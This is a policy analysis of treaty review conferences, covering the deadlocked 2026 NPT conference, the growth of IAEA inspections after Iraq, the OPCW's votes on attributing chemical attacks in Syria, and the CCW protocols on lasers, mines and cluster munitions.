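The eleventh conference opened on 27 April 2026, during a fragile ceasefire between the United States and Iran. American and Israeli forces had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and again from February 2026. On the first day, the United States objected at length to Iran's nomination as one of more than thirty vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post.

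The president, Do Hung Viet, tried to avoid the usual last-minute rush. He circulated a 13-page draft on 5 May, at the start of the second week, and revised it on 13, 17 and 21 May. Delegates received the last version, only eight pages long, around midnight as the final day began.

Viet had shortened the text largely by removing whatever a government might refuse to accept. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments, although they disagreed on almost everything else. The deletions included a reference to pledges not to use nuclear weapons first and references to a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which had expired in February.

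Viet also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons and another on safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, apparently to satisfy Russia. The cuts upset Japan, South Korea and several European governments. The United States tried to remove a passage urging the nuclear powers to ratify the test-ban treaty, but delegates kept it.

One paragraph, number 15, was still in brackets to show that members disagreed on it. It expressed concern about states that had not complied with their inspection agreements and ended with the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused to be singled out and complained that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities, which had been under IAEA inspection.

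The disputed words would not have created a new legal duty, because Article II already bars Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. Members disagreed over whether to criticise Iran's conduct without also criticising the countries that had bombed Iran.

When delegates returned at about five o'clock on 22 May, Viet announced that they could not agree and that he would not put the draft to the conference. His predecessors had put theirs forward in 2015 and 2022. If he had done the same, either the United States or Iran, depending on the wording, would have had to object in public. He told journalists that nobody had blocked consensus because there had been none to block, and that he had wanted to stay neutral. According to Rauf, China reportedly suggested that he withhold the draft.

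Withholding the draft avoided a public confrontation but also made obstruction easier, because each side could blame the other without having to raise the deciding objection. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the text and accused Iran of holding the members "hostage".

He then proposed adopting seven paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia and China did not, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). China argued that members could not pick out one part of a package. Chatham House also lists Iran as an opponent. The 2026 conference therefore did not adopt even the kind of procedural decision that members had agreed on in 2022.

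The dispute over Iran was probably not the only obstacle. Elbahtimy, who watched the final day in New York, thought that other unresolved differences could also have blocked the text, and that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether it passed. Rauf, a former IAEA official, sees the dispute as a trigger and blames the failure on the nuclear powers' refusal to accept new commitments.

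### Artificial intelligence in nuclear command

The conference also did not agree on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and order the use of nuclear weapons. Viet's first draft referred to keeping nuclear weapons under human control and to reducing the risks from new technologies, including interference with command systems. He had removed these references by the last version. Rauf says that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts.

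The draft document kept only a general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies, which lapsed when the conference ended without agreement. Many members had wanted the conference to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, but Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that it failed to do so. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, expects the discussion to continue, partly outside the treaty.

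### How nuclear inspections grew after Iraq

Iraq was a party to the treaty and accepted IAEA inspections throughout the 1980s. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given much wider powers by the Security Council found a large secret programme to produce material for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the agency visited regularly. Before the war, inspectors had checked the material Iraq declared and had little means of finding what it left out.

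The IAEA's Board of Governors took up the problem. It has 35 member governments, meets several times a year and can decide by vote.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1992 | The board confirms that the agency may request special inspections at undeclared sites, and asks states to provide designs of new facilities earlier |
| 1993 | The agency's staff begin work on a stronger inspection system |
| June 1995 | The board clears the way for measures that need no new legal authority, such as testing dust for traces of nuclear material at sites inspectors already visit |
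| 1996 | The board sets up a committee to negotiate further powers |
| May 1997 | The board approves the Model Additional Protocol |
| 2005 | The board tightens the rules for states with little or no nuclear material |

The Model Additional Protocol is a standard text for an agreement between the IAEA and a state that adds to the state's basic inspection agreement. The state must report on uranium mines, research related to nuclear fuel, the manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts, and certain exports. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples. This gives them a chance of finding an undeclared plant, or at least of noticing that the state's purchases and research do not match its declared activities.

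At the end of 2024, 137 non-nuclear-armed states had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the basic safeguards agreement, and four had neither. A table from the Japanese nuclear research agency JAEA (2026) shows that the five recognised nuclear powers also have protocols. However, inspections in those countries cover only selected facilities.

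The IAEA can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use only if the state has a protocol. For 2024, it reached that conclusion about 75 of the 137 states with a protocol, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025). For 61 others, it could confirm only that declared material had remained in peaceful use, because it was still assessing whether they had any undeclared material.

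The 2005 change happened in a similar way, on a smaller scale. Many states with hardly any nuclear material had a simplified agreement that suspended most inspections, and the IAEA's board decided that this was a weakness. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about states that keep the old version. In 2024 Fiji, Mongolia, Oman and Sierra Leone adopted the revised version, while Bolivia and Saudi Arabia gave up the simplified agreement altogether.

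Review conferences played a supporting part in strengthening inspections. The 1990 conference ended without agreement, months before inspectors discovered the Iraqi programme. In May 1995, a few weeks before the board's June decision, members backed stronger inspections as part of the package that made the treaty permanent. Later conferences endorsed the protocol and encouraged states to accept it. Conferences also reaffirmed the IAEA as the "competent authority" for checking that states keep to their inspection agreements, in texts reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

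This support probably helped governments justify the new powers at home. But the shock of Iraq gave them their main reason to act, and the board had begun acting three years before the 1995 conference. The number of states with both a basic agreement and a protocol also rose from 118 at the end of 2014 to 137 ten years later, even though two conferences failed in that period and states made no new NPT commitments.

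No review conference has made the Additional Protocol compulsory. Brazil and Egypt, among others, have resisted this, arguing that non-nuclear states should not take on more duties while the nuclear powers neglect disarmament. A review conference that led to progress on disarmament might therefore persuade some of the states that have not accepted the protocol to agree to its stricter inspections.

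Iran also shows the limits of the IAEA's powers. It signed a protocol in 2003 and applied it voluntarily without ratifying it, but stopped in 2021. After the attacks on its facilities, inspectors lost track of some of its nuclear material. The agency could still respond, and by October 2026 it had reported Iran to the Security Council, according to Arms Control Today. The review conference had not been able to agree on a sentence about the same subject.

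### Whether failed reviews do harm

Before the 2026 conference, Viet warned that the treaty might lose its credibility if another conference failed. Afterwards he called the result "disastrous for this regime". Andrei Belousov, who led the Russian delegation, said that Russia did not regard the result as a tragedy. He told a seminar that the treaty remained in force and that all its members had reaffirmed their commitment to it (RIA Novosti, *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО*, 2026).

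Both men had reasons for their views. Viet had spent years preparing for an agreement, while Russia had blocked the previous conference and came away from this one with no new obligations. Belousov was right that members were still legally bound by their existing obligations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also reminded them of this, though she urged them to take three failures in a row "very seriously".

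The treaty has survived failed reviews since 1980, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003. British Pugwash's *Looking back at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) found enough positive signs to reassure people worried about the treaty's future. Elbahtimy considers this kind of reassurance misguided because a treaty needs political authority as well as members, and members can withdraw that authority without formally leaving. Wan sees a risk that the treaty "simply fades into irrelevance".

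Smetana and O'Mahoney (2021) offer a more optimistic theory in *NPT as an antifragile system*. "Antifragile" is Nassim Taleb's term for systems that improve under stress, as muscles do. They argue that when a state breaks a rule, the others may condemn it together, clarify what the rule means and create new safeguards. Their two cases are India's nuclear explosion of 1974, after which exporting countries coordinated their controls on nuclear sales, and Iraq's secret programme, which led to the Additional Protocol.

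The Iraqi case is persuasive, but it does not show that failed conferences help the treaty. Smetana and O'Mahoney studied violations of the ban on spreading nuclear weapons, and most members could unite against those violations. At a failed review conference, members disagree about who is at fault, so they have no common position on which to base new rules. The IAEA's board could also respond to the alarm over Iraq with new powers, whereas the NPT has no such body of its own.

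Smetana and O'Mahoney also limit their theory, saying that a system can absorb only so much stress at once and needs time to recover between shocks. They would count it as decline if members left or settled for less ambitious goals. Members have not left, but the 2026 draft was less ambitious than the texts of 2000 and 2010. Rauf notes that delegates would only have "recalled" the commitments of those years, whereas earlier versions reaffirmed them.

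Davis Gibbons and Herzog (2022) argue in *Durable institution under fire* that the treaty benefited from a world dominated by one or two great powers, and that competition among several could weaken the features that made it last. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to protect the treaty in 1985 even though their arsenals were close to their Cold War peak. In 2026, the United States, Russia and China showed much less interest in protecting it.

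Frustrated states have pursued a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. In 2017, two years after the review conference failed over the Middle East, 122 governments voted for it at the United Nations, and it now has 99 parties. The campaign for the ban began before 2015, so the failed review was at most one cause. None of the nuclear powers has joined, so the treaty places no duties on the states whose weapons it was meant to eliminate.

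The clearest harm from the failures is therefore that members have agreed on no new substantive commitments through the review process since 2010. Any wider damage will be harder to detect, because it would appear first in refusals to accept stricter inspections or to put effort into the treaty. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* (2026) describes a related change in which governments increasingly regard disarmament, non-proliferation and nuclear energy as separate obligations rather than parts of one bargain.

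### Proposals to change the review process

The most developed proposal would have the nuclear powers answer questions about their own reports. Earlier drafts in 2026 had them present the reports to all members in every five-year cycle, followed by an interactive discussion. In the last version, Viet limited the presentations to the next cycle, removed the requirement for interaction, and moved the session to a "private plenary" that would probably have excluded outside groups. Even this weaker session would have given non-nuclear states a regular chance to compare what each nuclear power had promised with what it had done.

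The Netherlands and other governments proposed a conference in 2030, preceded by two preparatory sessions instead of three, with the second session closer to the conference. They hoped to make preparation more efficient and continuous. Rauf, who helped to draft the present system, objected that fewer sessions would leave less time to examine the nuclear powers' records. He also complained that, under the plan, members would have altered a 1995 decision without openly saying so. Members kept the existing schedule.

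Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues from the last three deadlocks that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if members cannot ignore them. Chatham House similarly advises against using the conferences to judge active crises. Following this advice might have saved some text in 2022, when one state objected to one subject. It would be harder to follow on the Middle East, because Arab states agreed to make the treaty permanent partly in return for the resolution on a regional zone. Iran's compliance is also a central concern of the treaty, so leaving it out would create a large gap in the review.

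Members could also accept results other than a single document. Arndt recommends flexibility about format, as in 1985, 1995 and 2010. This would require no change to the treaty or the rules, but governments would have to give up some bargaining power, because a state that can block the whole document has more influence than one that can block only the paragraph it dislikes.

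## Chemical Weapons Convention: new powers won by vote outside the review conference

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention also failed to agree at their last two review conferences, in 2018 and 2023. At other sessions over roughly the same years, they gave the treaty's organisation the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks, suspended some of Syria's rights, and added nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals. They made most of these decisions by vote.

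### Inspectors, a council and a yearly conference

The convention entered into force in 1997. It bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons, and it created an organisation with inspectors, the OPCW in The Hague. At the end of 2023 the convention had 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were outside it, according to Jakob's *Chemical weapon control and disarmament*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI.

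Members declare any chemical weapons they hold, along with industrial plants that handle certain chemicals, and the OPCW's staff check the declarations on site. In 2023 the staff expected to complete 194 of 200 planned inspections. That July the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile, which brought the total destroyed under OPCW supervision to 72,304 tonnes.

The treaty also provides for a board of independent scientists. BWC members are still trying to create one for their own treaty. The director-general can set up temporary expert groups without waiting for a review conference. The OPCW has taken up artificial intelligence through these advisory bodies. In 2023 the scientific board listed AI, machine learning and 3D printing among the developments to keep watching, and the director-general asked it to continue. In June of that year, a separate board on education decided to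 include the ethics of AI in its work.

### A delay of one day, then two-thirds

Under Article VIII.18 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, members seek consensus on matters of substance, wait 24 hours if they cannot reach it, and then decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. Abstentions do not count and, unlike at an NPT conference, a text does not also need a majority of all participating states.

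Three other provisions matter for the events of 2018:

- The conference can take up any question within the scope of the convention, including the powers of the Executive Council and the staff.
- Any member can request a special session. If a third of the members support the request, the session normally opens within 30 days.
- The staff carry out tasks that the conference delegates to them, as well as those in the treaty.

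Amending the treaty's articles is much harder, because a single vote against an amendment defeats it. So a new power's chances of adoption depend heavily on whether it counts as an amendment or as a task that the conference may delegate.

### The reviews of 2003, 2008 and 2013

The first three review conferences adopted their reports by consensus. The 2003 conference called for two action plans, one to bring in more members and one to help governments pass the laws the treaty requires. The Executive Council and the yearly conference adopted the plans that October. Membership rose from about 150 to 193 over the next fifteen years, though not all of the increase was due to the membership plan. Syria, for instance, joined in 2013 to avoid air strikes.

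The 2008 review conference's report was long but added few new duties. Switzerland wanted members to start discussing drugs that incapacitate people, which police or soldiers might spray into a building, but delegates left the subject out of the report. The yearly conference dealt with it by vote thirteen years later.

In 2013 members recommended inviting the chemical industry and scientists to review conferences, a practice they followed again in 2023, as OPCW's *Report of the Fifth Special Session of the Conference* (2023) records. They also agreed on guidelines for admitting non-governmental organisations. In 2023 Germany complained on behalf of 52 states that a few governments were undermining those guidelines.

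These were useful additions, but the yearly conference could have made them too. The 2003 action plans can most plausibly be credited to the review process, because the review drew members' attention to gaps in membership and national law, but other organs adopted and supervised them.

### The special session of June 2018

In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW to identify who was carrying out chemical attacks in Syria. The investigators held Syrian government forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the release of sarin, a nerve agent, at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They blamed the Islamic State group for other attacks. The Trench, a research blog on chemical and biological weapons, recounts that Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate in November 2017.

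The OPCW still had a fact-finding mission in Syria, but it could only establish whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. The director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, called this a "major gap", according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*.

Two more attacks followed in the spring of 2018. In March someone used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. In April an attack in the Syrian town of Douma killed dozens of people. On 30 May eleven governments, including the United Kingdom, the United States, France, Germany and Japan, asked for a special session. The session was the first at a member's request since 2002, according to a British government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018).

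The session opened on 26 June with 152 states taking part. OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session of the Conference* (2018) shows how the two days went:

1. Members could not agree even on the agenda, and adopted it by 98 votes to 9.
2. The United Kingdom presented a draft decision with the support of 30 other states.
3. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment. None won more than 23 votes.
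4. Russia and China withdrew a rival draft in favour of one from Burundi.
5. Members adopted the British draft by 82 votes to 24, and Burundi withdrew its own.

The remaining 46 states abstained or did not vote. The 24 opponents included Russia, China, Iran and Syria, but also India, South Africa and the Philippines, so the opposition extended beyond Syria's close allies. The decision would have passed even under the NPT's stricter rule, because the 82 states in favour were more than half of the 152 taking part.

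The OPCW's 2018 decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* instructed its staff to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. This applied to cases where the fact-finding mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and on which the earlier joint investigation had not reported. Outside Syria, the director-general can help identify attackers if a member investigating a possible attack on its own territory asks. The staff must also preserve evidence for a UN body that prepares criminal cases.

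### Whether the power exceeded the treaty

Russia, Syria and several other states have maintained that identifying attackers lies outside the convention and that the investigation team is therefore illegitimate. The treaty does not expressly give the staff the task of identifying attackers. It provides for inspections, for the Council to deal with doubts about compliance, and for grave cases to go to the United Nations. Opponents could argue that members were adding to the treaty, which requires an amendment that no member votes against.

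The majority relied on the conference's broad powers under Article VIII. It also cited a passage in the treaty's annex on inspections that requires reports on alleged attacks to include any information that might help identify the weapons' origin. The 2018 decision uses similar wording, requiring the staff to report all information "potentially relevant to the origin of those chemical weapons".

The majority has the stronger case on the treaty's text. The conference can review compliance and delegate tasks, and it is hard to review compliance with a ban on use without asking who used the weapon. The objection is stronger when it concerns the size of the step, because concluding that a named air force dropped a bomb goes much further than noting an impurity that points to a particular factory. But the investigators' conclusions do not penalize or convict anyone. The Council and the conference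 have to decide how to respond, under powers that the treaty clearly gives them.

No court has ruled on the dispute. If Russia's reading were right, Syria could have blocked the new power by voting against it. This helps explain why both sides cared so much about the legal form.

### The budget and the first reports

Opponents also tried to stop the work by refusing to pay for it. CBW Events reported that members could not reach consensus on the 2019 budget, which included money for identifying attackers. They could not reach consensus on the 2020 budget either. The dispute became routine, and in November 2023 members adopted the next two-year budget by 98 votes to 8, with 21 abstentions. The two-thirds rule protected the investigators, because under a strict consensus rule a single government could have blocked the money for work they already had a mandate to do.

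The director-general set up the Investigation and Identification Team in June 2019. Its first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the Syrian town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

| Date | What the team concluded | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | A Syrian Su-22 aircraft dropped a bomb containing sarin | At least 16 |
| 25 March | A Syrian helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine through the roof of a hospital | At least 30 |
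| 30 March | A Syrian Su-22 aircraft dropped a bomb containing sarin | At least 60 |

In each case the team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force was responsible, a lower standard of proof than criminal courts use. Syria did not cooperate or let the investigators in. The second report, in April 2021, reached a similar conclusion about a chlorine attack on Saraqib in February 2018. Quinn and Masterson (2021), in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, write that the team found no concrete evidence for Syria's claim that terrorists had staged the attack. By May 2023 the team had published three reports on five cases.

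### Two reviews that ended without a report on substance

The fourth review conference met in November 2018, five months after the vote. Delegates could not agree on how to describe chemical attacks in Syria, the earlier joint investigation or the new power to identify attackers. Syria opposed any mention of the joint investigation's findings, according to *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018).

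An open working group met 22 times between June 2022 and April 2023 to prepare for the fifth review conference, and its chair, Lauri Kuusing of Estonia, produced a draft that had broad agreement on most subjects. But members gave the conference only five working days in May 2023, fewer than any previous review conference.

On Wednesday, delegates made progress on industrial inspections, staffing, counter-terrorism and the admission of non-governmental organisations. They could not agree on the passages about Syria, because Russia and Syria rejected any reference to Syrian violations or the investigation team, while a larger group of states insisted on including both. On Thursday afternoon the chair, Henk Cor van der Kwast of the Netherlands, ended the talks a day early. Members then adopted a report that described the proceedings and recorded that they had not reached consensus.

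Van der Kwast blamed a lack of time, while the United States accused Russia of obstruction, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus*. More days might have helped delegates agree on the wording on staff or industry, but they had been repeating the same argument about Syria since before the 2018 conference. Guthrie, who observed the meeting for CBW Events' *The Fifth CWC Review Conference* (2023), thought stopping early may have kept positions from hardening further.

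Before the conference, some governments had considered putting the final document to a vote. The rules allowed this because a review conference is a special session of the same body that had voted in June 2018. Members kept to their custom of consensus at reviews, although the majority that week would probably have won a vote at another session. Some delegations said afterwards that they were glad nobody had forced a vote.

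The failed review did members less harm than the NPT's failed reviews did, because members could take up the unfinished business at their yearly conference. In November 2023 the conference relaxed the rule that staff must leave after seven years, allowing a few to stay up to three more. Russia dissociated itself from that decision but did not block it. Members also agreed to base the frequency of inspections at some chemical plants on risk. The week-long review in May had helped by bringing delegates closer to agreement on both subjects.

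### Nerve agents added by consensus in 2019

The convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what members must declare and what inspectors may check. Schedule 1 has the strictest limits. An unlisted poison is still illegal as a weapon, but inspectors have fewer ways to monitor it.

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1 after the Salisbury poisoning. Russia objected at first and proposed adding other chemicals. It dropped its objection after members accepted its proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The yearly conference adopted both sets of additions by consensus on 27 November 2019, as the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirms.

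This was the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect. It bound every member 180 days after formal notification, without ratification by national parliaments, because the convention has a simpler procedure for technical changes to its annexes. Russia and the Western states could still make a deal when each got something out of it, even on a subject closely tied to Salisbury and only seventeen months after the vote on identifying attackers.

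The new entries did not cover the Novichok that poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny in August 2020.

### Drugs that act on the nervous system

The convention allows some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control. Governments have long disagreed about whether this covers spraying powerful drugs, such as anaesthetics and opioids, as a fine mist. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid-based gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 100 hostages died, mostly from the gas.

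On 1 December 2021 the yearly conference adopted OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), under which such use is inconsistent with the exception for law enforcement. In a report published by Iran Watch, the US State Department said that the vote was 85 to 10 and that the United States led the effort partly because it suspected Russia and Iran of developing these chemicals as weapons.

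The Russian envoy, Alexander Shulgin, said that the decision contradicted the convention and did not specify which of about 10,000 substances it covered (TASS). A list would have made the rule clearer but easier to evade with a new drug, which is why the convention bans weapons by purpose. The decision's limited legal weight is a more serious problem. Under the reasoning in the whaling case, an interpretation that ten members opposed is not a subsequent agreement among all the parties. The decision guides the OPCW and shows governments how most members read the treaty, but Russia can still contest that reading. The BWC members' 1996 understanding on use has a firmer legal basis because it needed everyone's consent.

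### Suspending Syria's rights, and restoring them

The reports on Ltamenah led to the OPCW's first suspension of a member's rights. Article XII allows the conference to suspend a state's rights if the state ignores a Council request to correct a violation. In July 2020 the Council voted 29 to 3, with nine abstentions, to condemn Syria and set a deadline (EA WorldView). The motion needed 28 votes, two-thirds of the Council's 41 members, so it passed with one to spare.

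Syria had 90 days to declare the sites and munitions behind the attacks, disclose its remaining weapons and correct its original declaration, but did none of these. On 21 April 2021 the yearly conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, for a French-led proposal. OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) barred Syria from voting, standing for election to the Council or holding office. Syria remained a member with all its duties because the treaty does not allow expulsion.

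The suspension did not persuade President Bashar al-Assad's government to comply. Syria began to cooperate only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The new authorities accepted all the OPCW's mandates, including the investigation team's, and opened sites and archives. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, in June 2026 they declared weapons and facilities that Assad's government had hidden. This supported what OPCW staff had said for years, over Russian and Syrian objections, that Syria's earlier declaration was incomplete.

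Under the 2021 decision, Syria had to complete every required step before its rights could be restored. In November 2025 the yearly conference allowed the Council to decide on the basis of progress instead. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) states that this sets no precedent. In late June 2026, 19 of 26 issues were still open, but on 9 July the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Qatar proposed the decision, and 66 other states sponsored it.

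In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The OPCW's director-general estimated the extra cost of this work for 2027 at about €12.3 million. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, so the work may run short of money.

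### What the votes gained and what they cost

| Date | Decision of the conference | For | Against | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Identify those behind chemical attacks | 82 | 24 | 77% |
| November 2019 | Add chemicals to Schedule 1 | Consensus | | |
| April 2021 | Suspend some of Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 85% |
| December 2021 | Reject aerosolised drugs for law enforcement | 85 | 10 | 89% |
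| November 2023 | Restrict certain transfers to Syria | 69 | 10 | 87% |
| November 2023 | Adopt the budget | 98 | 8 | 92% |

The clearest gain was speed. Only 28 days passed between the request for a special session and the decision to identify attackers, although the first findings took almost two more years. The decision restored an ability that Russia had removed with its Security Council veto, and the findings provided the evidence for suspending Syria. Under a consensus rule, Syria and Russia could have blocked both the decision and the suspension.

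Votes work best when they instruct the organisation's own staff or take away a right that the organisation controls, and less well when governments have to act. In November 2023, for example, the conference called on members to stop certain chemicals and equipment from reaching Syria. The Republic's *Members of global chemical weapons watchdog vote to keep Syria from getting*, an Associated Press story, reported 69 votes in favour, 10 against and 45 abstentions. The 69 supporters were only about a third of the OPCW's membership. The restrictions were most needed in states likely to trade with Syria, but Syria's friends had little reason to follow a decision they opposed.

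Members also began voting on matters they might once have settled quietly. In November 2023 Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council for the first time, winning 65 votes when it needed 66. From May 2024, this kept a major chemical and military power off the body that handles compliance. Russian officials have accused the OPCW's staff of bias, and after the 2018 vote Russia's envoy questioned the organisation's future, according to a Reuters report in The Moscow Times, *Russia Envoy* (2018).

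The June 2018 vote explains only part of this, because the underlying disagreement was older. Russia had vetoed the joint investigation seven months earlier, and it would probably have resisted any review document that accused Syria, whether or not the OPCW had its own investigators. Guthrie argued in 2023 that members had little prospect of agreeing on broad documents until they resolved the dispute over the attacks. The vote did add a new grievance, and it gave opponents something to fight in every budget.

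Cooperation also held up better than the Russian warnings suggested. No member left, routine inspections continued, and members had destroyed the last declared stockpiles by 2023. The next review conference, due in 2028, should show how much of the damage came from the dispute over Syria. Syria's government now accepts the investigators, so members should find it easier to agree on the passages on Syria, although they also have to deal with allegations that chemical weapons have been used in Ukraine.

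## Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons: new protocols and the talks on autonomous weapons

Review conferences of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have led to more treaty law than those of the biological, nuclear or chemical treaties. Between 1995 and 2003, members banned blinding lasers, tightened the rules on mines, extended the convention to civil wars and wrote a protocol on unexploded munitions. They have added no legal text since. Members decide by consensus, and when they could not agree to ban landmines or cluster munitions, the governments that wanted a ban wrote separate treaties. In November 2026, members split similarly over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention.

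### A short treaty with protocols attached

The convention's main text, from 1980, has only eleven articles, on matters such as scope, membership and amendment. The restrictions on weapons are all in protocols, and a state must accept at least two of these to join. Negotiators wrote the first three along with the convention. They cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons such as napalm. The convention now has five protocols and 128 states parties, according to *Killerroboter* (2026), a report in the Swiss weekly WOZ.

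This design lets a government join the convention and accept only the protocols it likes. The United States ratified the convention with two protocols in 1995 but did not accept the ones on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers until 2009. Members can also add rules on a new weapon without reopening older ones. One worry about Iran's proposal to amend the Biological Weapons Convention was that it might reopen existing rules. The drawback is that members have different obligations. In a war between two of them, a protocol applies only if both have accepted it.

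The convention's review clause is weaker than those of the other treaties. Under Article 8, any member could ask for a review if no conference had met within ten years of the convention's entry into force in 1983. France did so in 1993. At the first review conference, members agreed to hold another by 2001, and they have held one every five years since.

| Review | Main results |
|---|---|
| 1995–96 | Protocol on blinding lasers; stricter mines protocol, with its own yearly conference and reports |
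| 2001 | Extension to civil wars; expert group whose work led to the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants |
| 2006 | Procedure for questions about compliance; no agreement to negotiate on cluster munitions |
| 2011 | No agreement on a cluster munitions protocol |
| 2016 | Expert group on autonomous weapons |
| 2021 | Expert group renewed; no agreement to negotiate |
| 2026 | Mandate to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, with its legal force left open |

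### Why members banned blinding lasers so quickly

By the 1980s several armies were developing lasers to disable gun sights and sensors, and some of these lasers were small enough for one soldier to carry. A beam that can damage a sight can also burn the retina of a person looking through it. Sweden and Switzerland raised the idea of a ban in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then brought together eye doctors, lawyers and military officers to study the injuries and the law. Government experts took up the subject in 1994, and the review conference adopted the protocol in Vienna on 13 October 1995.

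No army depended on blinding laser weapons yet, so governments gave up little by banning them. A Chinese company was offering a portable model for sale, and the United States had prototypes. Governments could see that the weapons would soon be cheap and that their own soldiers and pilots would be among the victims. The US government had opposed a ban but reversed its policy in September 1995 under pressure from members of Congress and campaigners, and cancelled its most advanced project that autumn.

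The definition also helped by removing the main military objection. The protocol bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses. Armies could keep the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can blind someone by accident, and could still aim lasers at an enemy's optical equipment.

The ban covers use and transfer but not development or possession, and there are no inspections. Nobody can say for certain whether armies have avoided these weapons because of the protocol or because they found other weapons more useful. But members did act before the weapon had spread, and the protocol still has wide support. In May 2026 it had 111 parties, including the United States, Russia and China.

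The review conference deserves much of the credit because it provided a place to negotiate and a deadline. The Swedish and Swiss proposal had made no progress in formal negotiations for eight years.

### Mines, civil wars and unexploded munitions

The delegates agreed on lasers in Vienna but not on mines, which were the reason France had requested the conference. They needed two more sessions and finished in Geneva on 3 May 1996.

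The revised protocol requires anti-personnel mines, which are set off by a person, to contain enough metal for a detector to find. Mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, with a backup that disables almost all the remaining mines within 120 days. Parties could delay meeting some of these standards for up to nine years. The revised protocol also covers civil wars and requires its parties to meet and report every year, so the review created a standing body as well as new rules.

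In 2001 the second review conference amended Article 1 so that the other protocols would apply in civil wars too. This mattered because few armed conflicts by then were wars between states. About 90 states have accepted the amendment.

The 2001 conference also set up an expert group on munitions that remain on the ground after a war. A year later the annual meeting gave the group a mandate to negotiate, and in November 2003 members adopted the fifth protocol. It requires them to record what they fired, share that information, and clear unexploded shells and bombs from territory they control once the fighting stops. Many of these duties apply only where "feasible" or "practicable". Consensus was easier to reach because no government had to give up a weapon.

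### Two treaties outside the convention

By the end of the 1996 conference, about fifty governments wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines but saw no prospect of getting one by consensus. Canada invited them to Ottawa that October. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the participants by asking them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty.

Negotiators completed the text of the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo in September 1997. Their rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so no single government could block it. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for its mines in Korea, and did not join when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

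Governments repeated the pattern with cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area. Many of the bombs fail to explode on landing, and these duds kill civilians later. Israel used large numbers of cluster munitions in southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006, and at the review conference that November a group of states proposed negotiating new rules. Members agreed only to more discussion. On the last day Norway announced that it would host a conference of its own, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

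This competition led some members of the convention to change their positions. In June 2007, four months after Norway's first meeting, the United States dropped its opposition to negotiating on cluster munitions in the CCW. Members then worked on a sixth protocol for four years.

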